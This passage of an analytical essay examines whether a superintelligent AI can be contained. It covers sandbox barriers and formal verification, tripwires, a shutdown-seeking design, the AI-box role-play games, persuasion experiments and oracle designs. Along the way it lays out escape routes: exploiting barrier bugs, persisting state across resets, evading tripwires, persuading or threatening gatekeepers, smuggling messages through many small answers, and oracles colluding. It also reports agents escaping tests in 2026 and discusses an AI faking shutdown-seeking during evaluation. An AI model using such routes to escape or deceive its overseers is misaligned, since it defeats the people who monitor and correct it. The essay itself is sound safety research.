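Engineers often use failure rates like these for parts that break by chance, such as light bulbs, but a boxed superintelligence could try to make the barrier fail when that would do the most harm.

Suppose a program checks every message leaving the box but, because of a bug, allows any message that begins with one particular 64-bit number. There are about 18 quintillion such numbers, so a tester who tried a billion every second could need up to 585 years to find it. An AI that could read the program might find the bug in an afternoon and get its first message through. The barrier would therefore stop almost every random error but would not contain an AI that had found the bug.

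A barrier's failure rate therefore depends on the model inside it. Ten thousand safe runs with one model are weak evidence that the barrier will contain its successor, if the successor can find mistakes that the first could not.

The AI's skill could also cause all the barriers to fail together. If there is a 1% chance that the AI can defeat anything its makers know how to build, the total risk is at least 1%, however many barriers they use.

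But however good an AI is at finding mistakes in a program, it can't put them there unless it helped to write the program. A superintelligence would never beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the child can follow a strategy that never loses. If people could build a barrier with no flaws, the intelligence of the AI behind it would not matter.

### Formal verification

Formal verification is an attempt to build software of this kind. Programmers write a precise description of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code matches the description for every possible input. A computer checks each step of the proof. For the message checker, the proof would cover all 18 quintillion numbers, including the one that random testing would almost certainly miss.

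In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core whose job includes keeping other programs apart. The code had about 8,700 lines, and the proof took about twenty person-years. Researchers later proved that a correctly configured seL4 stops information from passing between programs that its users want to keep separate.

These proofs rest on assumptions, and an AI could escape if one of them is false. The seL4 proofs assume that the processor works as its makers describe. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of processor flaws that let programs read memory they weren't allowed to access. The proof about information flow also leaves out timing, so it does not cover a program that signals by slowing down other programs. A proof about a computer's software also wouldn't normally cover the radio waves that the computer gives off.

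The other obstacle is size. A large AI runs on many computers, with graphics processors doing most of the calculation. Babcock and colleagues warn that the software controlling these processors is a considerable risk because it is very complicated and needs direct access to the hardware. They also expect that most existing sandboxes would need careful adaptation to contain a program spread over many machines. Developers could avoid verifying all of this by putting one small verified program between the AI's computers and the outside world. But the AI might still take over everything on its side of that program, including the records researchers use to judge it.

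Babcock and colleagues list the more exotic option of running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Even if the AI found a way to send messages out, nobody could read them without the key. But the calculations would be enormously slower, and whoever held the key would still read the AI's answers.

So people can build small programs that do exactly what their descriptions require. What they can't prove is that a description includes every physical effect an AI could use. For a very simple barrier on well-understood hardware, the remaining doubt might be small, and Bostrom's general point about overlooked flaws would then carry less weight. (Proving something about the AI itself, instead of the barrier, is a separate problem, and it runs into limits on what any computer can decide.)

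### Containers for testing

Babcock and colleagues accept that containment is only a temporary solution. It would let researchers test and develop AIs that will not need a container later. Such an AI might have learned to share human values, or it might help its makers find and fix its own bugs, a property called corrigibility. Developers are unlikely to get either right on the first attempt, so they need a container in which to make mistakes.

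Two of the requirements in their 2016 paper, a clean reset after each test and reliable checks on the AI, can improve the odds more than a stronger barrier would. To see why the reset matters, suppose again that there are two barriers, and that on each run the AI has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking each one. If it has to break both in the same run, it will need 10,000 runs on average. If it can save its progress, it can break one barrier and then work on the other, which takes only about 200 runs. Developers therefore have to remove anything that could survive from one run to the next. Babcock and colleagues say that the AI should never have the access needed to rewrite firmware, the basic software stored in the hardware. It also should not be able to read deleted files left on a disk.

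Checks help in a similar way. An AI with a 1% chance of getting out on each attempt will almost certainly succeed if it can keep trying. But if half of its failed attempts set off a tripwire, and the developers stop for good the first time that happens, its chance of getting out falls to about 2%. This holds only if the AI can't disable or avoid the tripwire, so Babcock and colleagues want to prevent it from examining the tripwires in detail.

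They separate tripwires into two kinds. A semantic tripwire checks the AI's thoughts for content such as a plan to deceive its developers. A technical tripwire checks for events such as the AI altering its own code. They thought in 2017 that researchers should start with the technical kind, because nobody yet knew how a general AI's thoughts would be represented. They also warned that developers might ignore a tripwire after too many false alarms. Green reports a related failure at OpenAI, where a team noticed unauthorised activity by an agent in late May 2026 and did nothing about it.

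Babcock and colleagues propose combining barriers of different types to deal with shared flaws. The five types they list are physical isolation, programming languages that restrict what code can do, operating-system sandboxes, virtual machines, and emulators that imitate a processor one instruction at a time. Two tools of the same type tend to have similar weaknesses, so a virtual machine inside an operating-system sandbox should be safer than one virtual machine inside another. This combination still won't protect against a flaw in the processor that runs both.

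They would judge a container by whether people can eventually become confident in it after many independent experts have examined it. They cite Schneier's Law, that anyone can invent a security system he can't break himself. One way to look for weaknesses is to put a human security researcher in the AI's position and see what the researcher can do. This is a sensible test of a container for an AI with roughly human abilities, but for a superintelligence it shows only that the easier escape routes are closed.

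How strong a container needs to be depends on its purpose. Light containment, such as a firewall or an ordinary virtual machine, may be enough for a team that does not yet have a human-level AI and only needs to hold an unexpectedly capable one until somebody notices. For a superintelligence, Babcock and colleagues would accept only heavy containment, which they define as a system that people have strong theoretical reason to think nothing can bypass. They expect competition to make such measures impractical, because any developer who adopted them would fall behind.

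Babcock and colleagues therefore largely agree with Bostrom about superintelligence. They add that boxes are worth taking seriously before AI reaches that level, because a container can then catch many failures and its users can learn from them. But it is hard to know when that period has ended. They say a container should stay secure even if the AI turns out to be significantly more intelligent than anyone expected, and light containment can't guarantee that.

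### Bad sandboxes or capable agents?

Several AI systems escaped from tests in 2026, and people disagree about what this shows about barriers. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, thought an openly available model from 2025 could have managed the same kind of escape as in the OpenAI case. He thought the case was surprising only to people who assumed that OpenAI had "sounder sandboxes". If he is right, the escape is evidence about OpenAI's precautions but not much evidence about what good precautions could do.

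Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that known methods would have prevented the OpenAI agents from breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. But they reject the idea that companies need only apply thirty-year-old security methods. They want more research on controlling agents, better tools based on existing research, and changes inside companies so that people use those tools. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with AI's abilities, given enough investment.

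Green's account contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI had left a publicly known flaw unpatched for weeks, which is ordinary negligence. But the agents had first got out through flaws that nobody knew about, which even quick patching could not have fixed. Better practice would have closed some escape routes and given staff more chances to stop the agents on others.

Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism is more plausible if AI improves gradually than if it jumps suddenly. If each new model is only slightly better than the last at finding flaws, developers can use the previous model to search for flaws and then fix the ones it finds. But a superintelligence might be so far ahead of every earlier model that it could use flaws none of them had been able to find.

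### An AI that prefers to be switched off

Most proposals try to make the barrier harder to break. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), suggests making part of it easy to break and giving the AI a reason to stop once it has done so. The AI's main goal would be its own shutdown. If it couldn't achieve that, its second goal would be to do useful work.

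Conitzer puts the AI inside two nested sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as possible, and the inner one is only strong enough that people would start to worry if an AI got out of it. A simple, reliable off switch sits between them. A weak AI can't reach the switch, so it keeps working. An AI with worrying abilities breaks out of the inner sandbox and presses the switch, which ends the run.

In one version, the developers set up a public website and tell the AI that a single visit to it will lead to immediate shutdown. If the AI ever becomes able to visit websites freely, whether by hacking or by persuading a person to do it, visiting that one is the quickest way to get the shutdown it wants. For an AI that might be good at manipulating people, Conitzer suggests puzzles about what other people are thinking, with the off switch as the reward. The puzzles would have to be easier than manipulating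 the AI's actual users.

The design is a kind of tripwire, but an ordinary tripwire catches only an AI that fails to notice or avoid it, whereas Conitzer's AI would look for this one. An unknown hole in the inner sandbox would therefore probably interrupt the experiment rather than let the AI escape, because it gives the AI another way to reach the switch. An unknown hole in the outer sandbox is still dangerous if the AI has some reason to go through it.

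Conitzer describes several such reasons. An AI that wanted to be certain of its shutdown might first create other AIs to ensure it, or rearrange the world to improve its chances. It might even shut itself down by blowing up the world. He would specify that it should stop quickly, by pressing the button, and with as little effect on anything else as possible. That requires defining a small effect, a problem Bostrom raised about oracles.

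To show what the design depends on, Conitzer sketches a proof that it would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous AI. He describes each AI by a list of its abilities and makes four assumptions about every dangerous combination:

- Some lower level of ability is enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers will test an AI between the two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That AI will immediately break out and press the button.
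- The developers will then stop building stronger AIs.

Under these assumptions, some earlier AI would have pressed the button and ended the programme before anyone built a dangerous one. Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong", and each could fail. Suppose that an AI can escape the inner sandbox with a hacking score of 50 and is dangerous at 70. If one model scores 45 and the next scores 75, the developers never test a model that can escape the inner sandbox but is not yet dangerous. They might also overlook a dangerous ability, and so provide no easy way for an AI with that ability to reach the switch.

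The fourth assumption depends on people. A company whose expensive new model keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Each time, the AI has to be more capable before it can reach the switch. Conitzer also considers a case where the AI works well for years, people come to depend on it, and it then finds a way to shut itself down. He suggests using puzzles that an AI will either solve at once or never solve.

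The third assumption is the hardest to reconcile with the usual reason for boxing an AI, which is uncertainty about its goals. Conitzer acknowledges that training might produce an AI that appears to seek shutdown during evaluation but pursues something else outside it. Such an AI would have no reason to visit the website or press the switch, and only the outer sandbox would be left to contain it.

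## Can the human gatekeepers hold out?

Even a flawless barrier would have people around it, and Bostrom thinks people are not secure, least of all against "a superintelligent schemer and persuader". Reason's review *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* interprets him as saying that the AI would eventually get out, which is stronger than the book's wording. Most of the evidence on whether an AI could talk its way out comes from role-playing games and experiments on ordinary people's opinions.

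### What an AI might say

The simplest appeal is to promise a benefit. A boxed AI might say that it could cure cancer within a month with access to laboratory records, and that people will die each day the gatekeeper hesitates. This argument would be hard to answer if the claims were true.

It is harder for an AI to threaten people it can't reach. In one threat that writers on AI boxing have discussed, the AI says it will create millions of conscious copies of the gatekeeper, put each in the same situation, and torture those that refuse to release it. The gatekeeper can't tell whether he is one of the copies. But a text conversation would hardly give the AI enough information to copy a person, and a gatekeeper who believed the threat would have a strong reason to switch the machine off.

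An appeal to sympathy seems to have worked in 2022 without anyone intending it. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was testing a chatbot called LaMDA and came to believe it was sentient. He published confidential information about it and invited a lawyer to represent it, and Google fired him. Lemoine was not guarding a boxed AI, and LaMDA almost certainly had no plan to escape. Still, he broke his employer's rules for the sake of a chatbot, which is roughly what a gatekeeper would have to do to release an AI. One case does not show how many other employees would do the same.

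The AI might also offer help that carries a hidden risk. Yudkowsky mentions a complex blueprint for a molecular-scale manufacturing device, and a supposedly "input-only" internet connection that can send requests to any website. A gatekeeper who accepted either might believe that the AI was still in its box.

### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky devised his game for people who said they could always refuse to let an AI out. He would play the AI and the other person would play the gatekeeper, in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. If he failed to persuade the gatekeeper to release him, he would pay them. He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean that July for $20, and both released him. Neither gatekeeper risked any money.

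After these two games, Yudkowsky wrote down rules. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up but may resist in any way, including by being illogical, flatly refusing or dropping out of character. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats. He wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses to release him, so it doesn't count if he tricks the gatekeeper into typing the words or gets a dangerous blueprint accepted.

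Other rules favour the AI. The AI player decides the result of any test within the story, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can produce one that works. The gatekeeper has sole authority over the release and can't consult real friends or make the AI address a committee. At least until the minimum time has passed, he also can't say that he will destroy the hardware if the AI argues for its freedom.

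Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger stakes and won one. In an endnote, Bostrom gives the total as three escapes in five games. Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself, and won many but not all of them. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Another player described losing in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

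Yudkowsky's rules let the players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more, so they can use tactics that would embarrass them in public. The secrecy also keeps readers from seeing the winning argument and deciding it would never have worked on them. When people ask Yudkowsky how he won, he replies, "Learn to respect the unknown unknowns."

### What a few secret games can show

Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three wins in five games would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if his opponents had been a random sample of gatekeepers. They were not, because when he published the rules, he would play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. Such people might be unusually stubborn, or they might be unusually willing to follow a strange argument to its conclusion,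 since they already debated superintelligence in their spare time.

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that no gatekeeper could ever be persuaded, so Bostrom doesn't need a precise success rate. He adds that whatever a human can do, a superintelligence can do too. He accepts that a real gatekeeper might be more strongly motivated than someone playing the role, but he thinks a superintelligence might still succeed where a human would fail.

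This works only if the game was a fair counterexample, which outsiders can't check without a transcript. A gatekeeper might have given in so that the public would take the danger seriously, which could be a good reason to lose a game but not to release a real AI. As a partial remedy, Hal Finney, a reader of Yudkowsky's page, suggested letting other people question the gatekeeper in public beforehand so that everyone could see how committed he was.

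Commenters in *ai box role plays*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether a real gatekeeper would be easier to persuade than someone playing the role. One thought a real gatekeeper would hold out longer because the fate of the world was at stake. Another replied that a real gatekeeper has to care about consequences, so the AI could persuade him that opening the box would lead to a better outcome. A player who only wants to win can ignore everything the AI says about the imaginary world. Under Yudkowsky's rules, he can type "k" after every message and read something else in between. The most impressive thing about the results is that some gatekeepers lost even though they could have done this.

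Tuxedage thought such tactics were against the spirit of the game and banned them. The change is realistic in one respect, because nobody would build an AI in order to ignore it. But a win under the new rules is weaker evidence about a gatekeeper who is determined to refuse.

### How persuasive current systems are

Experiments with current AI systems have far more participants than the box games, and their methods are public. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each group's effect against that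 of a chat with an AI about a non-political topic.

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm. The table gives Hackenburg and colleagues' results in points on the 100-point scale.

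| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost. The AI normally wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' pace and length.

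Slowing the AI cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, this number strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Bostrom expected a slow text terminal to make manipulation only slightly harder. It may hinder current systems more than he expected, though the slowed AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters. A superintelligence might also be more persuasive with each sentence.

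In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p compared with the control chat, and a conversation with the AI raised it by about 21p.

The effects mostly faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But a gatekeeper has to stay persuaded only long enough to open the box.

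### Open and hidden persuasion

To avoid suspicion, an AI might try to influence its keepers gradually, without asking for anything. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something similar on 3,160 registered voters in three US states. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a general-purpose chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. A third group used only the unmodified chatbot.

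Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. For support for payments of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The hidden campaign was weak partly because basic income seldom came up. Velez and colleagues had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage discussion of it, but 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, and those who did usually saw only a passing remark. Still, more exposure didn't seem to make the campaign more effective. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings for the subject had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

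Participants also rated the modified chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that keepers might notice an AI trying to covertly influence them. However, the chatbot was instructed to be restrained, and a superintelligence could choose its remarks far more carefully.

The open conversation is less reassuring, because that chatbot changed participants' views even though they rated it as much more likely to be trying to persuade them. Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade you is evidently not enough to keep it from succeeding.

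### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

Neither study asked anyone to break a promise. The participants lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and the donors were giving away money they had just received. A gatekeeper would have training, a standing instruction to refuse, and probably a job to lose. He could also come to believe that the AI deserved its freedom and still keep it boxed, because the decision was not his to make. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research finding that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

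According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide, Bostrom defines his "superpowers", including social manipulation, relative to other agents nearby. So an AI may be far better than any debater at arguing for its release and still fail, if no argument would move its gatekeeper.

But an average effect can make gatekeepers look safer than they are. If thirty gatekeepers can each open the box, the project fails to contain the AI when one of them gives in, even if the other twenty-nine become more determined to refuse. In the policy experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed the position the AI defended ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. Many people can therefore be persuaded to switch sides on a question they don't care much about. It is unknown how many could be persuaded to break a serious rule, and it could be very few.

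### Hawking's cat

Some critics doubt that intelligence gives much power over a creature that does not want to cooperate. In his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, Maciej Cegłowski (2016) imagined Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Even if Hawking studied feline psychology for years, he couldn't talk an unwilling cat into going in. An AI on a server would be in a similar position, since it would have to get what it wanted by talking to people. Cegłowski adds that a mind much more intelligent than ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

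MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, answers that people, unlike cats, act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so text alone can be enough to persuade, hire or blackmail them.

The experiments support MIRI on this point. Current systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing and already influence people better than trained humans do, so the gap in understanding that Cegłowski feared has not appeared. It might appear in some later, stranger kind of AI, but Bostrom's definition rules it out for a superintelligence.

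The cat wins because it only has to stay put, and a stubborn gatekeeper has the same advantage. Cegłowski describes how even a persuadable person can be stubborn, using an example from the writer Scott Alexander. As a young man, Alexander read one crank history after another and found each convincing until he read the next. He concluded that he should not trust his own feeling of being convinced. A gatekeeper could follow the same rule and treat a convincing argument for opening the box as a reason to call a colleague.

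MIRI also argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. Humans once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. An AI that talked to its keepers every day could learn what worked on them. Fully resetting the AI between conversations would reduce this advantage, as it does when an AI is trying to get past a technical barrier.

### Removing the single weak person

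In Yudkowsky's game, one person has the power to open the box, but a real project could require two people to approve any release. It could also rotate its staff, delay any approved release, and limit what the AI may say. In his summary for IEET, Danaher concedes that an AI that can only answer yes or no might find it difficult to trick a gatekeeper.

These measures can work against one another. Suppose 5% of suitable people would eventually release the AI if they talked to it for long enough. A project with one permanent gatekeeper then has a 5% chance of having picked such a person. If it rotates through twenty gatekeepers, each able to open the box alone, the chance that at least one is persuadable is about 64%. Rotation helps only if the shorter contact makes each person much harder to persuade.

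The effect of a two-person rule depends on which gatekeepers can open the box together. If any two of the twenty can do it, the chance that the group contains at least two persuadable people is about 26%. If they work in ten fixed pairs and only members of the same pair can act together, the chance that both members of at least one pair are persuadable is about 2.5%.

These figures assume that gatekeepers give in independently of one another. An argument that works on one engineer may well work on another with similar training and similar hopes for the project. A gatekeeper who has been won over can also start persuading the others. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective.

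A better arrangement might be to let the AI talk only to people who have no means of releasing it. The AI would then have to persuade one of them to persuade someone who could. This fails if the first person can release it without the second person's help, for example by bringing in a phone. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a night janitor with a mobile phone, who has no authority to release the AI but might be able to.

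A real project can also treat a request for release as a tripwire, but the game forbids this until the minimum time is up. Yudkowsky proposed a variant in which the AI faces some of this risk, because it can talk secretly to any member of a committee but that member may tell the others. He also suggested games against a full committee, but left others to try them.

A sensible AI facing such rules would probably never ask to leave. It would offer blueprints or code of the kind Bostrom warns about, which a rule about releases does not cover. Two gatekeepers who would never approve a release might both approve software the AI had written. To guard against this, they would have to understand the software well enough to see whether it did anything beyond its stated purpose.

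## Can an isolated AI be useful?

An AI that could send nothing out of its box could not talk anyone into opening it, but it would also be useless. For this reason Chalmers called a truly "leakproof" singularity "impossible, or at least pointless".

Still, the output that makes a boxed AI useful may be too small to let it escape. A doctor who asks which of two drugs works better needs only one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and could save thousands of lives with it. One bit can't carry a computer virus or a persuasive speech.

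Chalmers expected a superintelligence to work out human psychology well enough to know which messages would get it released, and concluded that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will". He thought this would hold even if nobody talked with the AI, as long as it had read human writing and people were watching what it did. This claim goes further than Bostrom's book. It is plausible if the observers can see a whole simulated world, but harder to believe if they see only a yes-or-no answer.

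### Why people would open the box themselves

Chalmers also pointed out that the AI's creators would control its release. They would presumably keep a way to connect it to the internet or to machinery, since many of its benefits may depend on that connection.

An investment firm might box its AI and have an employee approve each trade it suggests. If the employee can check 100 suggestions a day and the AI could make 10,000 good ones, the firm misses 99% of the good trades. With a better AI, the firm would miss even more, because the employee doesn't get any faster. A competitor that connects its AI directly to the market doesn't have this limit, and the firm may have to do the same or close.

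Sotala (2016) observes in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that confinement assumes the people who build an AI want to keep it confined. Even if a careful group confines its AI perfectly, this may do little good if another group later builds an AI and sets it free. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Sotala writes that someone might do so for profit, under competitive pressure, for crime or terrorism, or out of ethical or philosophical conviction. The creators might even put the AI in charge of a large corporation.

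The ethical reasons could appeal to conscientious people. Someone who believed a connected AI could end a famine would have a strong reason to connect it, and someone who thought the AI was conscious might regard the box as a prison. Chalmers thought switching off a simulated world full of conscious AIs would be a form of genocide, and suggested running it more slowly instead.

None of these motives requires the AI to manipulate anyone. The personal assistants that Green describes are already useful largely because they can read their owners' email and documents. This is good evidence that people will connect an AI when the risk seems modest, but weaker evidence that they would connect one they think could kill everyone. Governments do keep some dangerous things locked up. Only two laboratories officially hold the smallpox virus, for example, though hardly anyone could make money from it.

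### Oracles and spot checks

The most detailed early study of oracles is *Thinking inside the Box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. Their oracle answers questions in text from behind physical barriers, and its keepers add further controls on its output, memory and motives. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues that people could agree more easily on what a safe oracle is than on what a safe independent AI is. For example, libertarians and communists would want an independent AI to do very different things, but both would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately.

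Requiring accuracy alone would not stop an oracle from steering people, because many questions have several accurate answers. An oracle asked why a city's air is dirty could truthfully blame the cars, the factories or the mayor, and its choice might decide the next election. The requirement is more convincing for a question like whether a bridge will hold, which has one accurate answer.

The companion paper also suggests a way to catch lies. The keepers ask only questions they could answer themselves, given enough time. After the oracle answers, they pick perhaps a thousand answers at random and check them thoroughly. If the oracle lied 1% of the time, the chance that all thousand would pass is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

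Checking a sample of answers works much less well on an oracle that lies only when it matters most. If it gave 100,000 answers and only one was false, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 1% chance of including the false one. Its keepers could learn that it is usually honest and still not know whether it will be honest about the most important question.

Another proposal is to ask several different oracles the same question without letting them communicate. A lie would succeed only if they all told the same one, which is unlikely if their motives differ and none knows what the others want. They might still all tell the same lie if it was the obvious choice for any oracle trying to get out.

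Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did not think the methods they studied were enough to make an oracle safe. They proposed combining several imperfect controls, but a sufficiently persuasive answer could get past most of them.

### Questions that people could answer themselves

Roman Yampolskiy, one of Babcock's co-authors, tried to restrict the questions as well as the answers. The protocol in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) allows only "safe questions", which a person could answer without the AI's help. Experts review each question beforehand. Ideally, the possible answers are equally likely and the AI needs only one bit to choose between them.

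In Yampolskiy's example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. One will work, but she doesn't know which. If she chooses at random, she is equally likely to find the cure after three years or six, so the average is four and a half. An honest AI would save her a year and a half on average by telling her which to try first. A dishonest one could make her wait six years, but she might have waited that long anyway.

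The protocol therefore assumes that the AI can do no more than change people's luck. This limit is reassuring when the AI answers one question, but much less so when it answers many. Twenty yes-or-no answers can select any one of 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. Suppose a company uses an AI to make twenty design choices for a power grid, and exactly one combination would cause the grid to collapse. Random choices would produce that combination about one time in a million, but an AI with the goal of causing the collapse could produce it every time. Each choice could look harmless to the experts who reviewed it.

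The same arithmetic applies to messages. An alphabet of 32 symbols needs five bits per symbol, so twenty answers can spell out only four characters. Ten answers a day for a year can spell out 730 characters, or about 120 words. The AI would need a reader who knew to assemble the answers into text, which makes a hidden message less likely than a bad combination of choices. But in both cases the keepers would have to limit the total number of answers as well as the size of each one, and the total would have to include those that copies of the same AI give to other people.

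The protocol also rules out much of what people would want from a superintelligence. The scientist has to think of both cures herself, and the AI can never propose a third. If its choices keep turning out well, she will be tempted to ask for its own ideas. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy says that secure long-term confinement is unlikely to be possible, but that the protocol might give researchers "a little more time".

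### Answers that nobody reads

An oracle's designers might remove its reason to manipulate the reader instead of limiting how much it can say. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and could give at least one answer that would get it released. They try to design a reward that makes any such answer worthless to it.

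Their counterfactual oracle predicts something measurable, such as a company's profit. After it answers, a random process decides what happens next:

- Usually, the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read its answer.
- Occasionally, in what they call an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the real result and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

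The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by writing a manipulative one. It does best by accurately predicting what will happen if its answer stays hidden. For example, the reward could be −(F − o)², where F is the real result and o is the prediction. The oracle then maximizes its expected reward by setting o to the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer.

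Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. They assumed that publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 without a published prediction, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6. Publishing this raises the profit to 7.8, so the prediction is wrong.

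An ordinary oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do better to predict 10.5. The profit would then be 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The prediction would be accurate, but only because publishing it had raised the profit. A counterfactual oracle has no reason to look for such self-fulfilling predictions.

A counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, is more useful for some purposes than others. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes, people who ask about future risks hope to prevent them. They can use an estimate of how many people an epidemic would kill if nobody were warned. But an investor wants to know what a share will be worth after everyone has read the forecast. *Contest*, a post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles, says that a counterfactual answer might not mean anything real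 to its readers, because it describes a world they don't live in.

The design depends on an automated system that the oracle can't manipulate, and on questions that this system can settle. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for instance, people would have to test the treatment whenever an erasure occurred, without having seen the oracle's answer. The oracle also learns slowly. If one question in a hundred leads to an erasure, it needs about 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 of them.

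People could also undermine the design by accident. If the first oracle's answer is erased and they ask a second oracle the same question, the first may predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. If that answer is manipulative, an accurate prediction would include its effects.

A perfectly accurate answer could also be dangerous because it might contain a message from a hostile AI. Suppose people ask the oracle what a newspaper's front page would say in ten years if nobody read the oracle's answer. If a hostile AI would control the newspaper by then, the oracle might reproduce a message that the AI had written to manipulate people today. Asking for a single number would leave much less room for such a message.

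Developers also may not be able to create an AI that reasons in the required way. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that an oracle that ignores the effects of its own predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to make training more likely to produce one. It describes counterfactual oracles as potentially much safer than ordinary ones, but says the counterfactuals people have some idea how to implement are less safe than others they have no idea how to implement. Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument shows what an oracle should do if it pursues only the reward they specify, but a real system might learn to pursue something else.

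*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning. People would not have to discard real answers, but the design relies on the AI planning in that imagined world rather than the real one.

### Lists of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers that they believe is safe. For example, they might estimate the minimum length of a dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. The oracle then cannot give the answer that would get it released, whatever its goals.

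For example, the list might contain 26 companies, and the oracle might be asked which one's shares will do best next week. It gets a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst, and something in between for the others. The oracle can also answer questions that are harder to score. Its users could ask it for the most promising research project on a list, fund its choice and another project picked at random, then base the reward on how much better the oracle's choice turned out.

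The oracle's prediction may change the result, because people read it. For example, the oracle might earn the full reward by naming the small company whose share price would react most when investors rushed to buy on its recommendation. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same even if the oracle had said nothing.

The oracle must also care only about the reward for its current answer. One that cared about later rewards could give a series of individually safe answers that together led to its release. Using several oracles creates a similar problem. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle would choose from 32 messages believed to be safe, but nobody would have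 checked the 1,024 combinations. If neither oracle received its reward until both had answered, they could each contribute half of a dangerous message.

Armstrong and O'Rourke would prevent this by checking the first half of the answer, rewarding the first oracle and shutting it down, all before asking the second oracle. The method works only for questions whose answers split into parts that people can check separately. For example, half of a password can't be checked if the only test is whether the whole password works.

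The greatest difficulty is deciding which answers are safe, since that depends on what people will do with them. For example, "yes" is a safe answer when the oracle is asked whether a number is prime, but not when its keepers ask whether to connect it to the internet and intend to follow its advice.

### A room with one door
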